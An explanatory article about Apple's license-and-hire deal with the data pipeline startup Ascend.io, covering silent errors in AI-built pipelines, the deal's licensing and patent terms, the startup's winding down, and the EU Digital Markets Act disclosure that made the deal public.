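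Human engineers make these mistakes too. Four engineers wrote pipelines for five of the tasks, and 57 percent of the pipelines that passed the single run later failed silently. The models' rates on the same tasks ranged from 0 to 68 percent. The engineers were unpaid and didn't get the extra attempts that the models got, and four people are too few for a real comparison. Kothari wrote all the tasks alone and used a single database engine, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

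No single check catches every silent error. In the shop, the options would look like this:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if an expected column is missing | The renamed column | A column that keeps its name but changes its meaning |
| Stop if a channel reports no sales | The €0 for the website | Sales that are too high |
| Require each order number to be unique | An order counted twice | An order that never arrived |
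| Process the same file twice and compare | Orders added again after a repeated delivery | Duplicates within the file, which are wrong both times |
| Compare the total with the payment provider's records | Most wrong amounts | Sales booked to the wrong channel |
| Run on a few invented orders with a known answer | Wrong grouping, or cents read as euros | Cases that nobody thought of |

*Data Agents* (2026) describes an automated version of the last check. The system generates a small dataset, runs the new pipeline on it and compares the result with a separate interpretation of the user's request. This can fail if a language model produces both the pipeline and the interpretation and makes the same error in interpreting the request each time.

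Asking a second model to read the code is an even weaker check. Meng and colleagues had two models grade the work of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The models gave it 82 and 84 points, while the scripts that ran the code gave it 74.

Checks also determine whether a repair agent starts. In another of Peterson's scenarios, someone changes the way a pipeline joins two tables, and the sales report has 23 percent more rows because customers now appear twice. The agent finds the change only after a data quality check fails. In the survey described in *New dbt Labs Report Finds AI-driven Acceleration is Outpacing Trust and Governance* (Green, 2026), 72 percent of respondents prioritized AI help with coding, but only 24 percent prioritized AI help with managing pipelines, which includes testing.

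### Ten steps at 98 percent

Small error rates add up in a pipeline because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a ten-step pipeline has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing a mistake.

Now add a test after each step, and let the agent try again when the test fails. If the test catches a share *c* of wrong results and never rejects a right one, a single retry gives each step this chance of success:

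```
first attempt right + (first attempt wrong × caught × second attempt right)
= 0.98 + (0.02 × c × 0.98)
```

For ten steps, the results are:

| Share of errors the test catches | All ten steps right, one retry | All ten steps right, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

The quality of the test matters far more than the number of retries. With a test that catches 90 percent of errors, unlimited retries achieve only 0.3 percentage points more than a single retry. Most of the remaining mistakes never trigger another attempt because the test doesn't catch them.

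*ArrivalBench* shows the same effect with real agents. Letting one model correct its script after a failed test raised its pass rate on the single run by 32.5 points, but the retries fixed only what that first test measured. When Kothari compared pipelines by the same model for the same task, those that had needed a correction failed the later runs about as often as those that had passed immediately.

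The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But an agent often fails for a reason that persists, such as misunderstanding the task. Meng and colleagues ran four models three times on each task. Tencent's Hy3, the least consistent, solved 76 percent of the tasks at least once and 49 percent all three times. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been only about 5 percent. Some tasks were evidently easy for Hy3, while it failed about a quarter of the tasks all three times. Retries could help with the 27 percent it solved only once or twice, provided that a test could identify a successful attempt.

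### Specialized platforms and general coding agents

Ascend.io argued that its agents had an advantage because they worked inside the system that ran the pipelines. In the launch announcement by Carvajal, Knapp said the platform's AI "sees everything a data engineer sees". A general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can read the pipeline's code, but it may need access to several other systems for the logs, table definitions and history of earlier runs. Some of that information cannot be recovered later. For example, if nobody stored yesterday's column names, no model can compare them with today's.

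The platform could also make the agent's task easier. Many pipelines in *ArrivalBench* went wrong because the agent had to write code that updated old results as new data came in. With Ascend.io's smart transforms, the agent could write a query for the correct result and leave the updating to the platform. This should prevent many errors with late data, though a query that fails to remove duplicates would still count them. *ArrivalBench* did not test such a platform, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

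Mitra claims that a specialist agent can decisively outperform general ones, citing DinoAI's first place on ADE-bench. But the ranking alone does not show how much of the result came from the specialist tools and how much from the underlying model.

There is good evidence that the model matters a great deal. SWE-Agent, which was made for general software work, scored higher on ELT-Bench when only its model was changed. *DataClawEval* also used general agent software, and its top six models scored within two points of each other, so customers had several comparable models to choose from.

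Specialist knowledge may also be easy to copy. Kothari's one-paragraph warning eliminated the measured silent failures of the two best models. A platform can include such a warning in every prompt, which is an advantage over an engineer who forgets it. But an engineer can also add the warning once to a general agent's standing instructions, along with much of what Ascend.io wrote into Otto's rules.

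The repair process was not unique to Ascend.io either. Astronomer, which sells a managed version of Airflow, has an unrelated agent also called Otto. Astronomer's *How to use Otto to automatically investigate Dag failures* describes a process in which the agent diagnoses a failed run, a language model proposes the smallest edits that would fix it, and the software opens a pull request. Customers could also use Ascend.io's platform with outside agents instead of Ascend.io's Otto. *Set up the MCP server*, a guide that survives in an unofficial copy of Ascend.io's documentation, explains how to connect Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to the platform through eight tools for managing pipelines.

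Stronger general models would have improved Otto too, since it ran on them. Measuring what the platform added would require testing the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The launch announcement instead cites customers' reports of projects finished up to seven times faster and savings of up to 83 percent. These are best cases, and the announcement does not specify how the customers measured them or which tools they had used before.

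## What Apple received and what stayed with Ascend.io

Ascend.io owned the software around Otto and kept most of it after the deal with Apple. The Commission's entry, as Evans quotes it, describes in one sentence what Apple may do about Ascend.io's employees, intellectual property and patents. The contract is not public.

News sites have read the sentence slightly differently. Bergmann describes the patents as part of what Apple gets, while iMagazine's *Apple zawarło umowę przejęcia Ascend.io* (2026) ("Apple has made a deal to take over Ascend.io") says only that they could be transferred to Apple. The entry itself does not confirm that Apple has received any particular patent.

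### Job offers to "certain employees"

Apple may offer jobs to some of Ascend.io's staff, each of whom negotiates a separate employment contract with Apple. Anyone who declines or gets no offer remains an Ascend.io employee.

Paying for this right lets Apple approach Ascend.io's team openly and ask who built what. Apple could have recruited the engineers one at a time without Ascend.io's consent, because the startup is based in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But companies that discuss a deal often promise not to poach each other's staff in the meantime, and a startup that loses its whole team to one company may sue.

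The license also makes the hiring right more valuable. Suppose an engineer who worked on Ascend.io's fingerprint system joins Apple and builds a similar one from memory. Apple can freely use the engineer's general skill and anything Ascend.io published, such as the formulas in Knapp's slides. But unpublished details, such as how the system tracked a very large number of partitions without slowing down, may be trade secrets. Without a license, Ascend.io or a later owner of those secrets could sue Apple for using them.

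### The non-exclusive license

A license is permission to do something that the owner of the intellectual property could otherwise forbid. For a software company, that property usually consists of copyright in its code and documentation, trade secrets, trademarks and patents. The entry refers to Ascend.io's "intellectual property rights" without listing them.

If Apple has a copy of the source code and permission to change it, it could run the software on its own data or build one part, such as the change detection, into an internal tool. Apple probably has both, because a license would otherwise be of little use to a company that is hiring the programmers. The entry does not confirm either, and it gives no time limit or list of permitted uses.

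Apple cannot use this license to keep the software from others. Under US law, the holder of a non-exclusive license generally cannot sue others for copying the software, and needs the owner's consent to transfer the license to another company. The contract may give Apple more freedom to transfer it, for example to its subsidiaries.

The license does not cover the language models that Otto ran on, so Apple would have to sign its own contracts with their suppliers or connect the software to its own models. Spark and DuckDB are open-source, so Apple could already use both for free. A license to Ascend.io's intellectual property also gives Apple no right to see customers' data, such as the shop's orders.

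Ascend.io still owns everything covered by the license except the patents it transfers. It can keep running the software for its customers, license it to others, sell it or publish it.

### The assignment of "certain patents"

A patent assignment transfers ownership. In the US patent office's sample form, *Assignment of Patent*, the old owner hands over "the entire right title and interest" for the rest of the patent's term. Apple can then decide who else may use the invention and sue anyone who uses it without permission. Ascend.io loses these rights over the patents it assigns and would need Apple's permission to keep using the inventions. Contracts of this type often include such permission, known as a "license back", but the entry does not mention one.

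A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but it does not guarantee that the owner may use it. If another company holds a broader patent on comparing data by fingerprints, for instance, Apple could need that company's permission to use the method in its own patent.

The word "certain" suggests that Ascend.io may keep some patents. The patent on detecting updates with fingerprints would be a more obvious choice for a buyer interested in DataAware than the one on splitting operations, because it concerns the comparison that determines what has to run.

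Such a patent would let Apple forbid only what its claims cover. Claims are the numbered sentences that define the protected invention, and a product infringes one only if it contains every element of that claim. Suppose a claim requires the software to compute a fingerprint from both the code and the inputs, compare it with a stored one and rerun the step if the two differ. A tool that reruns a step whenever a file has a newer date would not infringe this claim, because it doesn't compute such a fingerprint. Databricks' method of adding a €5 correction to an existing total might not infringe it either, depending on how the engine detects the correction. So even a valid patent on Ascend.io's method wouldn't give Apple control over declarative pipelines in general.

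US patents normally last 20 years from the application date. Ascend.io started in 2015 and received the fingerprint patent in 2019, so that patent should expire between 2035 and 2039 if its owner keeps paying the fees. The patent office keeps a public register of assignments that lists the old owner, the new owner and the patents. Recording an assignment is voluntary, but a new owner who doesn't record one can lose the patent if the seller later assigns it to someone who doesn't know of the first sale.

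### Why own the patents and only license the rest

Neither company has explained this choice, but Apple has used the same combination before. Apple's deal with Animato, a California maker of avatars for video chats, also consisted of a right to hire certain employees, a non-exclusive license and a transfer, in that case of patent applications, according to ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications*.

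Apple can benefit from a copy of the code even if other companies have one too. But the main advantage of owning a patent over licensing it is the right to exclude others from using the invention, which a non-exclusive license doesn't give.

Apple seems unlikely to want that power to attack competitors. ip fray notes that Apple has not started a patent lawsuit in more than a decade, except in retaliation. But if a data company sued Apple for patent infringement, Apple could countersue only if it owned a patent that the company was infringing.

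Apple may also have wanted to keep the patents from other buyers. When a startup closes, its patents are among the few things it can still sell, and some buyers make their money by suing for infringement. A license would normally protect Apple itself, since a buyer of a US patent has to respect the licenses that earlier owners granted. But it might not protect Apple's suppliers or the developers who write software for its devices.

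Owning the code would have been less useful to Apple than licensing it, and more trouble. Ascend.io needed the right to run its platform for as long as it had customers, so if Apple had bought the code, it would have had to license it back to Ascend.io. Apple would also have had to check the whole codebase for open-source components and for promises made to customers. A seller can charge less for a license because it keeps the code and may be able to sell it again.

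### Shares, assets or a license

Apple's other entries in the Commission's list describe deals in which it bought more. In September 2025, MacDailyNews' *Apple acquires Irish chip firm IC Mask Design* (2025) quoted an entry under which Apple would acquire "the entire issued share capital" of the chip design company. BetaKit's *Apple strikes deal to acquire Canadian database software startup Kuzu* also reports a share purchase. The entry for the AI company Pointable, which Comte (2025) quotes, describes an asset purchase, with Apple acquiring "certain assets" and hiring certain employees in North America.

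All these entries mention hiring some of the employees, so that phrase does not reveal what kind of deal it is. The difference is in what Apple gets besides the people:

| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | License-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's example | IC Mask Design | Pointable | Ascend.io |
| Customer contracts | Stay in the startup, which the buyer now owns | Move only if the deal includes them | Stay with the startup |
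| Debts | Stay in the startup, which the buyer now owns | Stay with the startup unless the buyer takes them on | Stay with the startup |
| Staff | Keep their employer, which has a new owner | The buyer hires the people it wants | The buyer hires the people it wants |
| Code | Belongs to the startup, which the buyer now owns | Belongs to the buyer if the deal includes it | Belongs to the startup, and the buyer may use it |

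These are the usual results, but contracts can change them. Apple's deal with Ascend.io fits the last column only partly, because the patent assignment is in effect a small asset purchase. Whether EU merger law would treat such a deal as a merger is a separate question.

The form of the deal can decide who owes a customer money. Suppose the shop has paid Ascend.io €12,000 for a year of service, and it wants €2,000 back because the service ends two months early. After a share purchase, the shop's contract would be with a company Apple owned. Apple would not automatically be liable for the debt, but it would have a reason to make sure its subsidiary paid. After an asset purchase, the shop could claim the money from the buyer only if the buyer had taken over its contract. Under the terms Apple agreed to, the shop can claim only from Ascend.io, and getting the money depends on how much Ascend.io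 has left.

Apple avoids most of this risk, but it doesn't get Ascend.io's customers or the income from them, and it doesn't control what happens to the code. That would be a serious drawback if Apple wanted to sell data pipelines, but it might not matter much if Apple wanted the engineers and a copy of their work.

### Whether a competitor could still get the software

Other companies could in theory still license the technology, as noted by both Bergmann and *苹果已收购数据工程公司Ascend.io，扩大AI技术布局* (2026) ("Apple has acquired data engineering company Ascend.io, expanding its AI portfolio"), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

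In practice, a competitor that wanted the software would have difficulty finding someone at Ascend.io to negotiate with, because the company is closing and some of its staff may have left for Apple. If they reached a deal, the competitor would receive a large codebase without the people who understood it best. Apple had the chance to hire those people when it licensed the code, which makes the code more valuable to Apple than to anyone who gets it later.

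Patents could also be an obstacle. If Apple now owns the fingerprint patent, Ascend.io can't license it to others without Apple's permission, and a competitor that ran Ascend.io's code without such a license might infringe it. Apple would still have to respect the licenses Ascend.io's customers already had.

Ascend.io could also sell the code outright or give it away. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* reports that WhyLabs, which made a deal with Apple, announced it was shutting down and making its platform open-source, while its former chief executive and three colleagues took jobs at Apple. If Ascend.io also made its code open-source, anyone could study or run it, although the patents could still limit how others used it.

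None of these steps should end Apple's license. If Ascend.io dissolves, a buyer or its shareholders will get its remaining property. A new owner of a patent has to respect existing licenses. US copyright law has a similar rule for code if the license is in writing and the owner signed it before the transfer, which is almost certainly true of a contract with Apple.

Bankruptcy would be more complicated, because a bankruptcy court can let a company reject contracts that neither side has fully carried out. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for licenses to patents, copyrights or trade secrets. If a bankrupt owner rejects such a license, the license holder may keep using the property for the agreed period, as long as it keeps paying any royalties. It can't demand new work such as updates or repairs, but Apple would have little need for that work if it already employed the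 people who used to write the updates.

### What winding down involves

Ascend.io's notice refers to "winding down", in which a company stops taking new business, ends its contracts, collects what it is owed, pays its debts and distributes what is left. This is different from bankruptcy and dissolution, though people often confuse them. A company can wind down without going to court, and it may have plenty of money.

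In the United States, a company can use bankruptcy, a court procedure for dealing with debts, either to liquidate or to reorganize and keep operating. Creditors must stop collecting on their own while the court handles the case. Under federal law, the trustee managing the case can also try to reverse deals from the previous two years in which the company, while insolvent, gave up property for much less than it was worth. If Ascend.io made the transfer to Apple on 30 June 2026, a bankruptcy before the end of June 2028 could lead to an examination of what Apple paid.

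The news reports on the deal mention neither a bankruptcy nor a dissolution of Ascend.io, which is incorporated in Delaware. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence. Under Delaware law, the board and shareholders normally approve it, and the company files a certificate with the state. The company then continues for at least three years for limited purposes, such as settling claims and selling property.

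They also do not show that the deal caused the closure. The Sina article notes that Ascend.io's notice gives no reason for closing. If AppleInsider's date is correct, the agreement came first and the news sites found the notice four months later, but this order fits several explanations. Ascend.io may have decided to close and then looked for a company that would take its team. It may have been doing well enough until Apple's offer made closing more attractive. Or the companies may have negotiated the hiring and the closure together. Finding out would require internal documents, or at least Ascend.io's finances in early 2026.

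#### Customers

The parts of the notice that news sites reprinted contain no shutdown date and no instructions for moving to another product. Ascend.io may have sent these to its customers directly. Other companies' public notices show what customers need to know:

- The data platform DoubleCloud (2024) stopped opening new accounts on 1 October 2024 and gave existing customers until 1 March 2025 to leave. During those five months, its tool for transferring data was free.
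- Acho, which made software for building data applications, stopped billing immediately and told customers to export their data by 31 January 2026, after which it would delete everything. It also gave a reason, which was that it could not make the business pay.
- Mantle (2026) announced in June that it would shut down completely over the following months and eventually destroy its customers' data, so that no other company would get it.

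Ascend.io's customers had less data to save than Acho's, because most of them kept their tables in their own data warehouses. If the shop kept its data in Snowflake, its past sales figures would still be there after the shutdown, but no new ones would arrive. The seven o'clock report would stop or keep showing sales from the last day Ascend.io's software ran.

The shop's engineer would then have to rebuild the pipeline with another tool. The SQL queries are easy to move, and incremental transforms should not be much harder, since their notation is close to dbt's. Smart transforms would take more work, because the engineer would need a new tool that detects changes or new code for late and corrected orders. The written rules for Otto are plain text and could go into another agent's instructions. The records of earlier runs and fingerprints would be harder to replace, and the engineer should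 export whatever the platform allows while it is still running.

It would be sensible to run the old and new pipelines side by side for a week or two and compare their totals, including at least one day with a corrected marketplace file. Without an overlap, the engineer can only test the new pipeline against past results, so an early and definite shutdown date is very important to customers.

#### Staff without an offer

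Employees who receive no offer from Apple keep their jobs at Ascend.io at first, because someone has to support the remaining customers and close the accounts. When that work ends, Ascend.io has to fund any severance itself. California law requires employers to pay dismissed staff their unpaid wages and unused vacation immediately, but it does not generally require severance. If the company went bankrupt first, recent unpaid wages would be paid before most ordinary debts, up to a limit.

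Many startup employees accept part of their pay as stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. When they leave, they commonly have about 90 days to use the options they have earned. The shares can be a bad purchase when the company is winding down, because they have value only if money remains after everyone with a prior claim is paid.

### Who gets the money

In a share purchase the buyer pays the shareholders, but in a license-and-hire deal it pays the startup for the license and any patents, and separately pays the people it hires. Only the payment to the startup is available to its creditors and owners.

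Creditors are paid first, then investors, whose shares usually carry a "liquidation preference", the right to a fixed amount before holders of ordinary shares get anything. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares. Standard US venture contracts apply this order when a company dissolves or is bought, but a non-exclusive license alone may not count as a sale. The startup may therefore keep the fee until it pays a dividend or winds down.

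Suppose Apple pays a startup a $20 million fee. The startup owes creditors $4 million, and its investors are entitled to the first $40 million after that. The creditors get their $4 million, and the investors get the remaining $16 million, or 40 cents for each dollar they were entitled to. Ordinary shareholders get nothing. If Apple also sets aside $10 million in pay and stock for the people it hires, that money goes directly to them.

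The table shows how the result changes with different amounts. All figures are invented. For simplicity, investors receive only their preference, and ordinary shareholders get whatever is left.

| Fee to the startup | Apple's payments to new hires | Creditors | Investors | Ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | $4 million | $16 million | $0 |
| $15 million | $15 million | $4 million | $11 million | $0 |
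| $44 million | $10 million | $4 million | $40 million | $0 |
| $60 million | $10 million | $4 million | $40 million | $16 million |

An employee with 1 percent of the ordinary shares gets nothing unless the fee exceeds $44 million. If the fee is $60 million, the employee gets $160,000. For a colleague who moves to Apple, the new job may matter much more than the old shares.

Apple pays $30 million in both of the first two rows, but the second moves $5 million from the investors to the new hires. This can create a conflict of interest for a founder who negotiates the deal and expects to join the buyer. Investors have some protection because they often have board seats and the right to veto major transactions. Employees with ordinary shares usually have neither.

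Ascend.io raised a total of $50 million. If all of it carried the usual liquidation preference of one dollar per dollar invested, ordinary shareholders would receive money only after the company had paid its debts and returned $50 million to investors. Its remaining cash and any proceeds from selling the code would go toward those payments.

Google's deal with Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool, shows how unequal the results can be. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology non-exclusively and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. About 40 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees reportedly moved to Google. According to later reports, about half of the money went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. Some of those who stayed behind, especially recent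 hires, reportedly got nothing from the deal.

Three days after the Google deal, the AI company Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and intellectual property. This improved the position of the remaining employees, because Cognition promised them all a share of the proceeds and waived the usual waiting period for their stock. The sale was possible because Google's license was non-exclusive, so Windsurf still had a complete product to sell. It also had paying customers and most of its staff. Ascend.io has kept its code too, but it announced its closure without naming a buyer, and any buyer would not get the patents that went to Apple.

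## How an EU disclosure rule made the deal public

Apple and Ascend.io are both American companies, and neither announced their deal. US law rarely requires such an announcement. A listed company has to tell investors only about deals large enough to matter to them, and merger filings with the US authorities are confidential. But Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Apple to inform the European Commission of certain deals regardless of their size, and the Commission then publishes a summary of each one.

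### Why Apple has to report its deals

Article 14 applies only to gatekeepers, which are companies that the Commission has designated because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion, and also runs a service, such as an app store or a browser, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

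The European Commission designated Apple and five other companies as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, and added iPadOS to Apple's designation in April 2024. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Apple challenged its designations for iOS and the App Store in court and lost in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). If Apple had won, it would still have been a gatekeeper for Safari and iPadOS, so it would still have had to report its deals.

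Most of the DMA's obligations took effect six months after designation, but the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025) explains that the duty to report deals applied immediately.

Article 14, reprinted in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, covers any "intended concentration", the EU merger law term for a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. The target must offer digital services or enable the collection of data. Ascend.io sold software over the internet, so it qualifies. The article sets no minimum price, and the target doesn't have to be European or compete with Apple.

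A license-and-hire deal is less clearly a concentration, but a gatekeeper can report one without conceding that it is. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied that year's review of the DMA, mentions several such precautionary filings, including some about small companies that the gatekeeper wanted mainly for their employees. The Commission encourages gatekeepers to report a deal when in doubt.

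Apple also has a financial reason to be cautious. Ribera Martínez (2023) notes in *The European Commission's Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform* that a gatekeeper that fails to report a deal or reports it incorrectly risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover. Apple's sales were about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine would be about $4.2 billion. Filling in a form costs much less, so the entry for Ascend.io doesn't show that either Apple or the Commission considers the deal a concentration.

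### Informing the Commission is not asking for approval

Under EU merger law, by contrast, companies must notify the Commission of a merger if their turnover exceeds certain thresholds, and they generally may not complete it until the Commission approves. Even under the lower set of thresholds, at least two of the companies must each have more than €100 million in annual EU turnover. Ascend.io raised only $50 million from investors in total and is very unlikely to have had sales that large, so the deal almost certainly didn't need the Commission's approval, even if it was a concentration.

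Article 14 requires Apple to inform the Commission of a deal after signing the agreement and before carrying it out. There is no waiting period, and the Commission does not approve or reject deals under this article. A deal's appearance on the public list means only that Apple reported it and that enough time has passed for publication.

The Commission also passes the information to the EU's member states. A national competition authority can use it to check whether its merger rules apply, or to ask the Commission to examine the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the second option by ruling that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review.

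The DMA allows the Commission to temporarily ban a gatekeeper from making acquisitions, but only as a remedy for "systematic non-compliance", according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission must first have issued at least three decisions within eight years that the gatekeeper broke the DMA's main rules, and then carried out a separate investigation. By April 2026 Apple had received one such decision, with a €500 million fine for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store.

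### What Apple files and what the public reads

The Commission published a four-page template for these reports in July 2023. Ribera Martínez describes its five parts: summaries of the deal, details of the companies, details of the deal, figures for any core platform services involved (the DMA's term for services such as app stores and browsers), and a declaration that everything is correct.

The gatekeeper writes two summaries, a confidential one and a public one of up to 500 words. The European Commission's questions-and-answers page lists what the public summary should contain. Most of the other information stays confidential:

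| Information | In the filing | Expected in the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the companies | Yes | Yes |
| What the companies do | Yes | Yes |
| Nature of the deal | Yes | Yes |
| Rationale for the deal | Yes | Yes |
| Transaction value, or an estimate | Yes | No |
| EU and worldwide turnover | Yes | No |
| Overlap between the companies' products | Yes | No |
| Data that the deal would allow the gatekeeper to collect | Yes | No |
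| The target's intellectual property and other valuable assets | Yes | No |
| Countries where authorities review the deal | Yes | No |

Gatekeepers have generally followed the template, according to the European Commission's staff document, so the Commission probably knows roughly what Apple paid, how much Ascend.io earned and why Apple wanted the deal.

The roughly 30-word sentence Evans quotes from the public entry describes the nature of the deal but doesn't give a reason for it. The careful legal wording, such as "certain employees" and "certain patents", is probably Apple's own, since the gatekeeper supplies the summary.

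Even the confidential price may be hard to interpret. Article 14 requires disclosure of the "transaction value" but doesn't explain how to calculate it for a license-and-hire deal. For example, if a deal includes a $20 million license fee and $10 million in pay and stock for new hires, its value could be $20 million or $30 million, depending on whether the pay and stock count as part of the price. The difference can matter to authorities in Germany and Austria, who can review some deals worth more than €400 million and €200 million respectively, even if the target has little turnover. It wouldn't matter in this example, but it could in a deal as large as Google's with Windsurf.

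### What happened on 30 June

Bergmann, citing AppleInsider, reports that the deal was complete by 30 June 2026. Some news sites took the corresponding date for Huxe, another startup in a deal with Apple, as the date of the agreement, while others took it as the day Apple informed the Commission.

The European Commission's annual reports support the second interpretation. The *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that the Commission publishes each summary "along with the notification date", meaning the date the gatekeeper reported the deal. The previous year's report has the same wording. Neither mentions a signing or completion date.

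The timing of the news is also consistent with 30 June being the date the Commission received Apple's information. According to its questions-and-answers page, the Commission aims to publish summaries on a rolling basis, no earlier than four months after it receives the information. News sites reported the Ascend.io deal on 30 October, exactly four months after 30 June. If Apple had signed on 30 June and informed the Commission a week later, the summary should not have appeared before 7 November. The Huxe entry also came to light exactly four months after its date.

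Another Apple deal followed a similar schedule. *Apple acquires app design tool 'Play'* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that Apple told the Commission in February it would buy certain assets from the company behind Play. The article appeared on 29 June, at least four months later.

In an article of 6 November, Bergmann wrote that the list had been updated just under two weeks earlier. This is probably a loose description, because the first reports about Ascend.io date from 30 October, a few days after that.

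The most likely sequence for Ascend.io is therefore:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Apple and Ascend.io sign the agreement | On or before 30 June 2026 |
| Apple informs the Commission | 30 June 2026 |
| The deal takes effect | On or after 30 June 2026 |
| The Commission may publish the summary | From 30 October 2026 |
| News sites report the deal | 30 October 2026 |

Nothing in the public record shows that the deal was signed and took effect on 30 June, though both are possible. A license-and-hire deal may not have a single completion date. The license could take effect on signing, the patents could change hands a week later, and employees could start at Apple over several months.

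This reasoning holds only if the deal was a concentration, because the rule that a gatekeeper must report a deal before carrying it out applies only to concentrations. If Apple filed as a precaution and the deal was not a concentration, Apple could lawfully have hired people and received the license before 30 June. Relying on this would have been risky, however, because the Commission might have disagreed.

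If Ascend.io went bankrupt, the two-year period for challenging an underpriced transfer would run from the date of the transfer, not from Apple's report to the Commission. If Ascend.io assigned its patents in September 2026, for example, a bankruptcy filing as late as September 2028 could still lead to a challenge.

### How many deals gatekeepers report

The Commission's annual reports give one total for all gatekeepers:

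| Year | Deals reported |
|---|---|
| 2023 (from September) | 3 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 36 |
| Total | 55 |

The 2025 report put the number of deals for 2024 at 15, and the 2026 report corrected this to 16. These figures don't include the Ascend.io deal because Apple reported it in 2026.

The number of filings more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, though gatekeepers may not have bought twice as many companies. The total includes precautionary filings, and gatekeepers may have become more willing to report doubtful cases. Both annual reports mention several deals made mainly to hire people. The European Commission's examples for 2025 include Google's deal with Upollo and Amazon's with Pixwise. According to the staff document, the vast majority of acquisitions in 2025 focused on AI, the field where license-and-hire deals were attracting the most attention.

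The public list is always at least four months behind. In early December 2026, for example, it shows no deal that a gatekeeper reported after early August. As of its April 2025 report, the Commission had published summaries for only nine of the 15 deals it had counted for 2024. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many startups Apple has recently made deals with.

### Too little information or too much

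The summary leaves out details of the deal such as the price and the list of patents. It also appeared when Ascend.io was already winding down, too late for customers or competitors to influence what happened to the company. National authorities have the full information, but they cannot share Apple's business secrets with the public.

The staff document calls the information from these filings "very valuable". Its example is that they confirmed gatekeepers' growing interest in AI and helped shape a consultation on the subject. However, its section on Article 14 does not name any deal that an authority investigated, changed or blocked because of a filing.

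That is a weaker criticism than it seems, because Article 14 has other purposes. Ribera Martínez lists four from the DMA's preamble:

- to help the Commission review whether a company is still a gatekeeper
- to keep the list of its designated services up to date
- to follow broader trends in competition
- to make it easier for member states to refer deals to the Commission

Only the last of these is directly about examining individual deals. If Apple bought a messaging app with 50 million European users, the Commission might have to apply the DMA to that app too, and a report on the deal would give the Commission early warning. Ascend.io's customers were companies with data teams, so its software was never likely to reach that scale.

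Many supporters of stricter rules worry about "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a startup to eliminate a future competitor. Ribera Martínez argues that catching these was not the main aim of Article 14 and that there is limited evidence of how often they happen. Apple did not sell a data pipeline product that competed with Ascend.io's, and Ascend.io remained free to license its code to others, although its closure after the deal may look like a killer acquisition.

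Ribera Martínez points out another way a filing could lead to action. In *Towercast* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities can examine some completed mergers as a possible abuse of a dominant position. An authority that learned of a deal from Apple's report could try this even if the deal was too small for merger review. But it would have to show that Apple was already dominant in the relevant market, which would be difficult for data engineering.

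The opposite complaint is that the Commission asks for too much. Article 14 itself requires a description of the companies, their turnover and the deal. In its template, the Commission also asks how the companies' products overlap, what intellectual property the target has, and which authorities worldwide have to review the deal. Ribera Martínez finds these additions hard to reconcile with the principle that the Commission should ask only for what is necessary and proportionate. In a license-and-hire deal, the gatekeeper also has to describe a company it isn't buying, so it may need the startup's help with the figures.

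The burden of filing looks modest. The seven gatekeepers made 36 filings in 2025, an average of about five each, and all of them have large legal departments. Apple's lawyers would already have collected much of the information while negotiating the deal.

Secrecy is a more convincing concern. If the Commission had published the summary on 1 July, some of Ascend.io's employees might have learned from a news site that Apple was hiring only part of the team. Customers might have left while the company still needed their payments, and Apple's competitors would have had an early hint of its plans. The law requires the Commission to take account of companies' legitimate interest in protecting business secrets, and the staff document gives this as the reason for the four-month delay.

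But the delay can hurt people outside the deal. Suppose the shop relied on Ascend.io for its morning sales report, and Ascend.io had not yet told customers it was closing. News of the deal in July would have given the shop's engineer four more months to choose a new tool and run both pipelines side by side. The delay is the same whether the startup plans to continue or to close.

The Commission's 2026 review found that the DMA did not need revision, and its staff document concluded that the template was "fit for purpose" and required only strictly necessary information. The Commission was assessing its own work, and its account of Article 14 focuses on the benefits of transparency without weighing what the public summaries leave out. The next review is due in 2029. Until then, Apple's smaller deals will probably continue to become public as the Ascend.io deal did, at least four months late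 and without a price.

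## Whether the deal counts as an acquisition

"Acquire" has at least three senses here. In the ordinary business sense, Apple acquires a company by buying it, usually by buying all its shares. Under EU merger law, gaining lasting control of part of a business is enough, and the result is called a concentration. Headline writers use the word more loosely, for almost any deal in which a large company gets a startup's people or technology.

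Apple did not acquire Ascend.io in the ordinary business sense, because under the known terms Apple gets no shares in the company and no say in how it operates. The sentence Evans quotes from the Commission's entry does not use the word "acquire", unlike the entry for Apple's purchase of IC Mask Design.

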